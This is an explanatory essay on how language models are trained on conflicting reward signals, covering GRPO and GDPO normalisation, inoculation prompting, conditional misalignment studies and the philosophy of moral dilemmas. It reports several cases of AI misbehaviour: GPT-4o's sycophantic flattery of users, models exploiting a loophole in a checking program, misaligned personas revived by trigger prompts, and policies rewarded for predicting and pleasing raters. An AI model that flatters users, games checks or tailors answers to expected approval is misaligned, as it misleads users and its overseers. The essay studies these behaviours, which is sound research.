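*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding et al., 2024) treats every recorded preference as a separate objective instead of combining the criteria, and looks for a set of policies instead of one. The algorithm starts with many candidates, shuffles the preferences and works through them in order, discarding the candidates that rank a pair wrongly unless that would discard all of them. When two preferences contradict each other, the one that comes first decides which candidates remain, so different shuffles select different candidates.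 In the example, some shuffles leave a policy that ranks A first and others leave one that ranks C first. B can also come first, although both criteria favour C over B. If the shuffle starts with B over A (for harmlessness) and then A over C (for helpfulness), only candidates with the order B, A, C remain, and the algorithm keeps them even though they all violate the later preference for C over B.

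The best policy for each group of like-minded raters is provably Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy satisfies all the same preferences and more. The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors. If a rater mislabels a pair, the algorithm may also keep policies that serve nobody. Someone still has to decide which of the remaining policies a given user should get.

### Adding rewards before or after normalising them

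GRPO can also hide conflicts between rewards. When a response has several rewards, developers usually add them up and then compare the total with the group's average. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this can hide differences between totals. Suppose a group has two responses, each of which can earn two one-point rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 produce the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

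Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results. In a group with one copy each of A, B and C, the advantages are:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.03 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.61 |
| C | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.41 | +0.64 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which doesn't change their signs here. A and B have the same total, so GRPO pushes both down equally. Under GDPO, A's high score on one criterion almost exactly offsets its low score on the other, and nearly all of the downward push falls on B.

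Separate normalisation doesn't settle a direct conflict between two responses. If the group contains only A and B, A's normalised scores are +1 and −1, and its advantage is zero under both methods. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses that each earn one point: two earn it from the first reward and one from the second. Under their formula for GDPO, the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues state that they would be non-zero.

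Normalising also discards the size of each difference. Suppose A were only 0.1 more helpful than B but still scored −1 for harmlessness. Adding the scores first would give A a total of −0.9 and move the policy strongly away from it. GDPO would rescale both gaps to one standard deviation, so A and B would tie. This hardly matters when rewards are all 0 or 1, as most were in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but it could matter a great deal when one criterion measures serious harm.

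GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the experiments. In one, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, was trained to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. Before training, it solved 29.8% of AIME competition problems, but 91.5% of its responses exceeded the limit. Training with GRPO reduced the share of responses over the limit to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. Training with GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%.

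Under both methods, the policy learned the easier criterion first. The length reward reached nearly its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. With a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or even 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With a lower weight, a policy can still earn the easy reward without meeting the harder criterion, which the conditional reward prevents.

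### User approval and GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

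The arithmetic from the lock example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores +1 for user approval and −1 on the primary signal, and a candid reply scores 0 on both. If the primary signal has 60% of the weight, the flattering reply scores −0.2 overall and training moves the policy away from it. If a new approval signal reduces that share to 40%, the flattering reply scores +0.2 overall and training moves the policy toward it, even though neither reply's individual scores have changed. These numbers are only illustrative because OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

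The episode is good evidence that a change in the mix of rewards can get past a large developer's checks. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to catching one that has learned to please them. Some expert testers did report that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

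The episode is much weaker evidence about the approval signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI published no comparison that removed one change and kept the others, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would keep using feedback but give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

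### When the policy can see which standard applies

A combination rule is necessary only if one policy has to satisfy both criteria at once. Suppose instead that every prompt carries a label, "judge by helpfulness" or "judge by harmlessness", and that the policy can read it. A now has a clear advantage over B under the first label and a clear disadvantage under the second. If A and B start out equally likely, the best policy gives A with these probabilities:

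| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Judge by helpfulness" | 73% | over 99.99% |
| "Judge by harmlessness" | 27% | under 0.01% |
| No label, equal sum | 50% | 50% |

Training has made the policy more likely to choose A in one context and less likely in the other. If both labels are equally common, A's overall probability is still 50%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see no effect from training. The policy could learn the same split from a surface trigger such as a turn of phrase, but here the developer wants the split.

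A real policy uses the same parameters in both contexts, so some of what it learns in one may carry over to the other. Much of the recent evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour under an instruction that asks for it, then remove the instruction. Most of these experiments train the model to imitate examples and don't use verdicts, but they also test whether behaviour learned in one context stays there.

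In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on contradictory examples, maths problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent. Adding a matching instruction to the French examples instead had the reverse effect.

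Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training on them changes little, including how the model behaves without the instruction. The meaning of the instruction matters. In a test with examples of insecure code, an instruction that described the flaws prevented wider bad behaviour, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them did not.

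In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues rewarded a model for a mixture of playfulness and brevity but wanted it to learn only playfulness. They trained it with an instruction to be brief, and without that instruction it kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. They measure this carry-over as k, the change in behaviour without the instruction divided by the change with it. k is 0 if training changes behaviour only when the instruction is present, and 1 if it changes behaviour equally in both contexts.

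Their model also predicts that an instruction can be too strong. Suppose the instruction makes the untrained model brief 90% of the time, but only 60% of the training examples are brief. Training then lowers brevity by 30 percentage points with the instruction and, if k is 0.5, by 15 points without it, even though most of the training examples were brief. Wichers and colleagues observed cases of this kind.

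The separation can also appear when models learn to exploit a faulty check. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained on number puzzles under an instruction that described a loophole in the checking program. They exploited the loophole when they saw the instruction but almost never otherwise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses labels more directly. It tells the model which evaluation will apply, so that the model can learn from weak feedback without treating that feedback as the final standard. Its two small experiments give only initial evidence that the labels steer behaviour.

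### How well the separation holds

The boundary between contexts is often less precise than the wording of the instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without such an instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format of those answers. Of the ten trained with it, seven did so at most 1% of the time when asked without the instruction. Including the instruction again raised the rate to nearly 100%.

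Other instructions also brought the persona back. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction, triggered it. But models trained with a different instruction returned to the persona only under prompts very close to that instruction.

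Two later studies help explain these false alarms. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the training context with an invented token and found that the behaviour depended more on the token's presence than on its meaning, so negating the instruction often still triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived the behaviour more strongly when the model's internal activity was closer to its activity in the training context. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did.

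The way developers produce the training data affects the leak. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them, then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. It gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. After training on its own examples, similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered any misalignment. Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement from using its own examples. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own responses, so it may separate contexts better than imitation does, but they didn't test this. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped, reducing DeepSeek-V3.1's misaligned answers under the training instruction from 6.3% to 3.1%.

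A user who types the training instruction can therefore often bring back the behaviour it was meant to contain. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested an improved method, which also trains on clean examples, on three models of about 30 billion parameters. Typing the instruction still produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the tests that could show an effect. When they replaced the English instruction with a token that users can't type, the rate was at most 8%.

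A policy can also learn to behave differently in contexts that nobody labelled. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to general questions were misaligned. Asking for the answers as a Python string raised the figure to 25%.

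## What conflicting verdicts tell an agent to do: the philosophical analysis

A policy that can detect which standard applies can give a response in one context and withhold it in another. When both standards apply at once, training still changes the policy's probabilities, but it is less clear that "this action is right" and "this action is wrong" together give an agent any guidance. Philosophers have debated this for about sixty years, mostly using examples of people with incompatible duties.

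### Whether one action can be both required and forbidden

Much of the debate goes back to Bernard Williams's essay *Ethical Consistency* (1965), which distinguishes two forms of moral conflict. In one, a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both. In the other, some features of an action require it and others forbid it. Agamemnon, the Greek commander in myth, learns that his fleet can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. He ought to sacrifice her as a commander but ought not to as her father.

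Beirlaen (2011) explains in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* that Williams thought the second form reduces to the first. Agamemnon has a duty to further the expedition and a duty not to kill his daughter, and only the facts stop him from fulfilling both. The lock-picking answer fits this pattern. A chatbot should help a curious user and should not help a burglar, but the same answer would help both. But the reduction works only if each verdict has a separate reason behind it. Beirlaen doubts that there is anything morally interesting to say about an authority that both commands and forbids an action without giving reasons. A +1 and a −1 on the same response, with no reasons attached, look very much like that case.

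Williams also compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires, and thought they were more like conflicts between desires. Contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so noticing the contradiction gives someone a reason to drop one. Conflicting desires can both survive, and the frustrated one may return as regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that people must regard a conflict of beliefs as something they can eliminate, but need not regard an ethical conflict that way. Likewise, raters who disagree about the lock-picking answer may both have noticed something true, whereas raters who disagree about a sum can't both be right.

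Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that such conflicts don't show that anything is wrong with the rules. One of her examples, discussed by Greenspan (1983), is a doctor who ought to save each of two patients in equal need but can't save both. Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them. In a card game, for example, black cards might beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. These rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but they are consistent because some shuffles never produce a conflict. Marcus adds that people still have a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer conflicts arise. For a developer, that would mean revising the criteria or the range of available responses, not just choosing weights.

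This kind of consistency is easy to achieve. Rules that reward helpfulness and punish harm are consistent in this sense because in some possible world no helpful answer is ever harmful. But consistent rules can still fail to guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's secrets and must also tell the court about the client's perjury. The lawyer could follow both rules in a world where clients never lie, but can't follow both when a client commits perjury.

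### Why opponents think one verdict must give way

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out the main logical argument against genuine dilemmas:

1. The agent ought to do A.
2. The agent ought to do B.
3. The agent can't do both.
4. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
5. Anyone who ought to do something can do it.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 imply that the agent ought to do both A and B, but lines 3 and 5 imply that the agent has no such obligation. So at least one line must be false. McConnell thinks lines 1 to 3 can't all be true in an adequate moral theory.

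Williams rejects line 4, known as the agglomeration principle. A person in Agamemnon's position thinks he ought to do each of the two things, but not that he ought to do both. Other defenders of dilemmas reject line 5, the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Rejecting agglomeration altogether blocks some reasonable inferences. In an example Beirlaen borrows, Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, but Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. Anyone would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but reaching that conclusion requires combining the two obligations. Beirlaen therefore proposes that obligations combine only when the agent can fulfil them together.

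A second argument doesn't use agglomeration. If an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but doing B rules out doing A, then it seems that the agent also ought not to do A. The same action is then both obligatory and forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles behind this argument are harder to give up than those behind the first. W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher whom McConnell quotes, thought that accepting such a result would "put an end to all ethical judgment".

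Defenders of dilemmas also appeal to regret. If someone would reasonably regret either choice, perhaps they have failed in a duty either way. McConnell replies that regret is appropriate whenever something good has been lost, even after the right choice. Remorse does imply wrongdoing, but we can't assume the agent should feel it without already assuming that the dilemma is genuine. Fives (2024) likewise objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

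The plausibility of moral dilemmas depends partly on what "wrong" means. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) assumes that calling an action wrong condemns the person who did it, or makes blame or guilt appropriate. The more seriously we take that judgement, the harder it is to accept that a blameless person could be unable to avoid it. A rater's thumbs-down is a much less serious judgement, so two opposite ratings are weak evidence of a dilemma.

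The hardest cases for opponents are symmetrical. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Neither child's claim outweighs the other's. Opponents answer that she is required to save one child or the other, not each of them. On this view, when the reasons for two responses are equally strong, a policy may give either one, and neither response is both required and forbidden.

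### How one conflict can make everything obligatory

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, accepting both verdicts may make every act obligatory. Suppose a chatbot ought to explain how to pick the lock and also ought not to explain it. By agglomeration, which combines separate obligations into one, it ought to explain and not explain. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including "the chatbot insults the user". Deontic logic normally includes an inheritance rule, under which anything that an obligatory act logically implies is obligatory too. The chatbot therefore ought to insult the user, and by the same reasoning it ought to do everything else.

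Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion. Standard deontic logic avoids it by ruling out conflicting obligations, on the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontic logic objects that standard systems make two conflicting obligations equivalent to an obligation to do the logically impossible. A person can have conflicting obligations without being obligated to do the impossible.

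Logics that tolerate conflicts break the chain at one of three points. Some drop the rule that a contradiction implies everything, some restrict agglomeration and some restrict inheritance. A mild restriction on agglomeration may not be enough, though. Giordani (2020) shows that explosion can return even if only compatible demands combine. In the lock example, the steps are:

1. The chatbot ought to explain, so by inheritance it ought to explain or insult the user.
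2. It also ought not to explain.
3. It can satisfy both demands by insulting the user without explaining, so they combine.
4. Together they imply that it ought to insult the user.

This is a problem for Beirlaen's proposal if the conflict is between "explain" and "don't explain". The last step no longer follows if the conflict is restated as "help the user" and "don't help burglars", since those duties clash only because of the facts. But it follows again if obligations also extend to whatever the facts make unavoidable, as the second argument against dilemmas assumes.

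Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte's more flexible logic combines obligations as far as possible. It gives the same results as standard deontic logic when there is no conflict, so it handles Smith's case correctly. All of these repairs stop a conflict over one action from spreading to unrelated actions, but none determines whether the chatbot should explain lock-picking. Conflicts do not spread this way in reinforcement learning, because opposite rewards for the lock-picking answer do not create a reward for insults.

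### Rules that nobody can follow

*The Morality of Law* (1964), by the legal theorist Lon Fuller, lists contradictory rules among eight ways an attempt to make law can fail. In Fuller's example, a statute requires car owners to fit new licence plates on 1 January and also makes it a crime to do any work on that day. Fuller points out that this isn't strictly a logical contradiction, since a government can order people to do something and then punish them for doing it. The statute fails in practice, because law is supposed to direct conduct by rules and a motorist who has read both provisions still can't obey both.

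The licence-plate statute passes Marcus's test, because in some possible world nobody owns a car. It fails a stricter test, which requires that an agent can satisfy a moral theory in every possible choice situation with a finite number of options. Gustafsson (2018), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, describes this requirement as compelling. Rating guidelines that count every refusal as unhelpful and every answer on a sensitive topic as harmful would also fail this test.

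Courts often reconcile contradictory statutes by interpretation, for example by deciding that fitting plates doesn't count as work. They can do this because they know what each rule was for. A training algorithm that receives only the two penalties doesn't have that information, so it can't reconcile them this way.

### Three readings of a mixed verdict

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross resolved conflicts between duties by treating them as considerations that count for or against an action. What a person ought to do depends on their combined weight. In the standard terms, which Knoks and Slavkovik use in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a contributory judgement concerns one consideration, and an overall judgement takes all of them into account. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and pass a drowning child on the way. Overall, you are required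 to save the child. The promise still counts as a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you owe your friend an apology. On this reading, "right" and "wrong" are short for "right in one respect" and "wrong in another", so they don't contradict each other. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, this view implies that only the stronger reason can produce a requirement.

Weighing assumes that one side is stronger or that the two are equal. Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other. If they were equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, but that doesn't seem right. Critics reply that such cases may only show that "more creative" is vague,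 or that people don't know the answer.

A third possibility is that one verdict is true and the other false, and the agent doesn't know which. McConnell stresses that this is not a dilemma. Historians sometimes have evidence for two incompatible hypotheses, and nobody concludes that both are correct.

These readings give different advice about a response that has received +5 and −5 when the only alternative scores 0:

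| Reading | What the two verdicts mean | Effect of a small extra reason for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Two reasons of equal strength | Settles the choice |
| Parity | Two values with no exact exchange rate | Usually settles nothing |
| Uncertainty | One true verdict and one false one | Settles the choice for now, but finding out which verdict is true matters far more |

Ordinary training on the sum can't represent parity, because it makes a trivial improvement decisive. If the response and its alternative both have a reward of 0 and start out equally likely, a bonus of 0.1 for the response raises its probability to 73% at β = 0.1 and to over 99.99% at β = 0.01.

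### Letting moral theories vote

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman applied the third reading to learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Each ethical theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's rewards by its credence and add the results, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on that sum.

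Different moral theories have no common scale, which makes their verdicts difficult to combine. Suppose an agent can push one person in front of a trolley to save five others. The agent has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which scores the push at +4 for the net lives saved, and 60% in a theory that forbids using people as a means, which scores it at −1. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = +1, so the agent pushes. If the second theory scored the push at −10 instead, the sum would be −4.4 and the agent would refuse. A theory that simply forbids the act doesn't determine whether the score should be −1 or −10.

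Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried two voting systems. In Nash voting, a separate learner for each theory is trained to allocate a limited supply of votes, so it has to save them for the choices that matter most under that theory. In variance voting, the agent rescales each theory's preferences so that they vary by the same amount on average across situations. This resembles the separate normalisation in GDPO, except that a theory can still count for more in a situation where its stakes are unusually high. Both systems weight each theory's votes by the agent's credence in that theory.

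The experiments tested the agents on trolley problems in a small grid world. Uncertainty between theories helped restrain the extreme behaviour that can come from full commitment to one, but each voting system had its own weaknesses. Nash voting tended to miss compromises acceptable to every theory. The experiments are a proof of concept with hand-written reward functions. Someone still has to choose the theories and credences, since anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't include them.

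### When majorities contradict each other

Voting on verdicts has a further problem when the verdicts depend on reasons. Suppose three raters agree that the lock-picking answer is acceptable only if it is both useful and safe:

| | Useful? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every rater is consistent, but the majority is not. It holds that the answer is useful and safe, and that it isn't acceptable.

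Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any consistent set of individual judgements, treat all judges alike, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question. No such procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgements on questions connected in this way. The result resembles a Condorcet cycle, but concerns judgements about what is true rather than rankings.

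In training, the direction of the update can therefore depend on whether the developer asks raters about each criterion or about the answer overall. Scoring each criterion by majority gives the answer +1 for usefulness and +1 for safety, so any sensible combination is positive. Scoring the overall verdict by majority gives −1. If the alternative scores 0, the first method moves the policy toward the answer and the second moves it away. Averaging produces the same conflict, with mean scores of +1/3 for usefulness, +1/3 for safety and −1/3 overall. The first method's result is consistent with the majority view on each criterion, but it overrules two of the three raters. The second method follows those two raters, but no majority accepts a reason for their conclusion.

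None of these raters faces a dilemma, because their disagreement is a conflict between people. *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell, 1988) distinguishes conflicts within one person from conflicts between people, such as Antigone's duty to bury her brother and King Creon's duty to prevent the burial. Each of them can do what they ought to do, though they can't both succeed, so the conflict does not directly challenge the principle that "ought" implies "can". Training one policy on all the raters' verdicts turns their disagreement into a conflict for a single agent.

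### What a single reward leaves out

A response's scores affect the average policy-gradient update only through their mean, so verdicts of +5 and −5 have the same average effect as two verdicts of 0. The first pair may come from a serious moral conflict and the second from indifference. The variance of the verdicts would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't show whether a disagreement came from a dilemma or from careless rating.

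Knoks and Slavkovik make a related criticism of reinforcement learning in general, asking which moral concepts a reward could represent. It can't stand for "right" or "wrong", because rewards come in degrees and rightness does not. It might stand for a reason, or for being good in some respect. But an action normally has several reasons for and against it, and these are of different kinds. Smoking, for example, is pleasant but unhealthy. A single reward can represent an action as good or bad in only one respect.

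Knoks and Slavkovik apply this to two systems. In the first, researchers taught an agent to play *Pac-Man* without eating ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for eating a frightened one. The agent learned a second set of rewards from demonstrations and switched between a high-scoring policy and a constrained one. They object that the second set mixes game points with moral penalties, so nobody can say which standard an action meets. The second system keeps a separate reward for each value and ranks the values strictly, satisfying the highest first. That makes it possible to talk about different moral reasons, but the ranking is the same in every situation, even though saving a child matters more than keeping a dinner promise and an important promise can matter more than preventing a slight harm. Ross had already made this objection to ranking moral rules. A ranking also can't resolve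 a conflict between two demands that come from the same rule, as in Sophie's case.

Separate rewards for moral values may still not be enough. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that everyone accepts one correct moral theory and builds it into household robots. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never returns, because under that theory it ought to be helping the world's poorest people. Even if everyone agreed about morality, it would still sometimes conflict with other standards, such as the law and the user's instructions. A response can therefore be right by one standard and wrong by another, even when both are applied correctly.

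### Being shaped by verdicts and being guided by them

These points suggest that contradictory verdicts shape a trained policy without guiding it. A verdict shapes a policy if it changes the policy's probabilities. It guides the policy if the verdict, or the reason for it, plays a part in how the policy chooses. Fuller's motorist needs guidance and can't get it from contradictory rules, but a policy doesn't have to follow its rewards to be affected by them. The algorithm applies one update after the +5 and another after the −5, whether or not the policy represents either number.

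Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a more general argument for separating the two. Suppose someone rewards a robot for putting litter in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. The robot was probably not representing the reward when it acted, so training does not strengthen a desire for reward. If the robot later learns that a button delivers reward, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button, since its training has not made it choose actions for the sake of reward. On this account, reward builds habits and ways of thinking, and it shouldn't be read as a statement of how good an outcome is.

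If Turner is right, a +5 and a −5 for the same action strengthen and then weaken some of the same computations in the policy. The −5 is then not a statement that the action is wrong, and the two rewards together are not a dilemma for the policy.

Several researchers disputed the argument in the comments. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. Steve Byrnes answered that this depends on what the system has tried. If it comes to care about the task early on, it may deliberately avoid experiences that would change its goals. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible when rewards always differ slightly from the intended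 task, because a system trained on human ratings can almost always do a little better by working out what the rater will like. Chris van Merwijk's main objection was that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper he co-wrote, already contained the basic point.

Finnveden's objection applies especially to contested responses. Suppose half the raters give response A +5, the other half give it −5, and response B always earns 0. A policy that always gives A, or always gives B, averages 0. But a policy that can predict the rater's type from the prompt with 90% accuracy can give A when it expects approval and B otherwise. Its average reward for A is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = +4, and since it gives A half the time, it averages +2 overall. Systematic disagreement therefore rewards a policy for predicting its raters. Random disagreement doesn't create this incentive, because the verdicts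 can't be predicted.

Such a policy would be guided by verdicts in the sense that its expectation of approval would help determine its choice, but it wouldn't be guided by the reasons behind them. It would treat a rater's concern about burglars as a fact about the rater. A simpler policy could get the same +2 through habits triggered by certain words in the prompt, without any idea of a rater, so high reward alone doesn't show which policy training has produced.

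Turner later limited the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the common algorithms for language models. The essay also leaves open how starting from a pretrained language model affects that argument. This is a large gap for chatbots, because their training before reinforcement learning includes text about raters, rewards and moral dilemmas. They can also take written standards as input, although the experiments with labelled contexts suggest that they don't always respond to an instruction's meaning.

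The claim therefore holds for a bare reward, which reaches the policy only as an update, but not for everything a policy might learn from rewards or read in a prompt. Knoks and Slavkovik describe reasons as guiding action when they figure in someone's reasoning. One could look for such guidance in a policy by changing the reason but not the request, for instance by adding that the user is a locksmith locked out of their own shop. A policy that responds to the risk of burglary should then become more willing to explain, but so would one that had only learned that the word "locksmith" tends to precede approval. Telling them apart would take many variations that change the risk without using familiar words.
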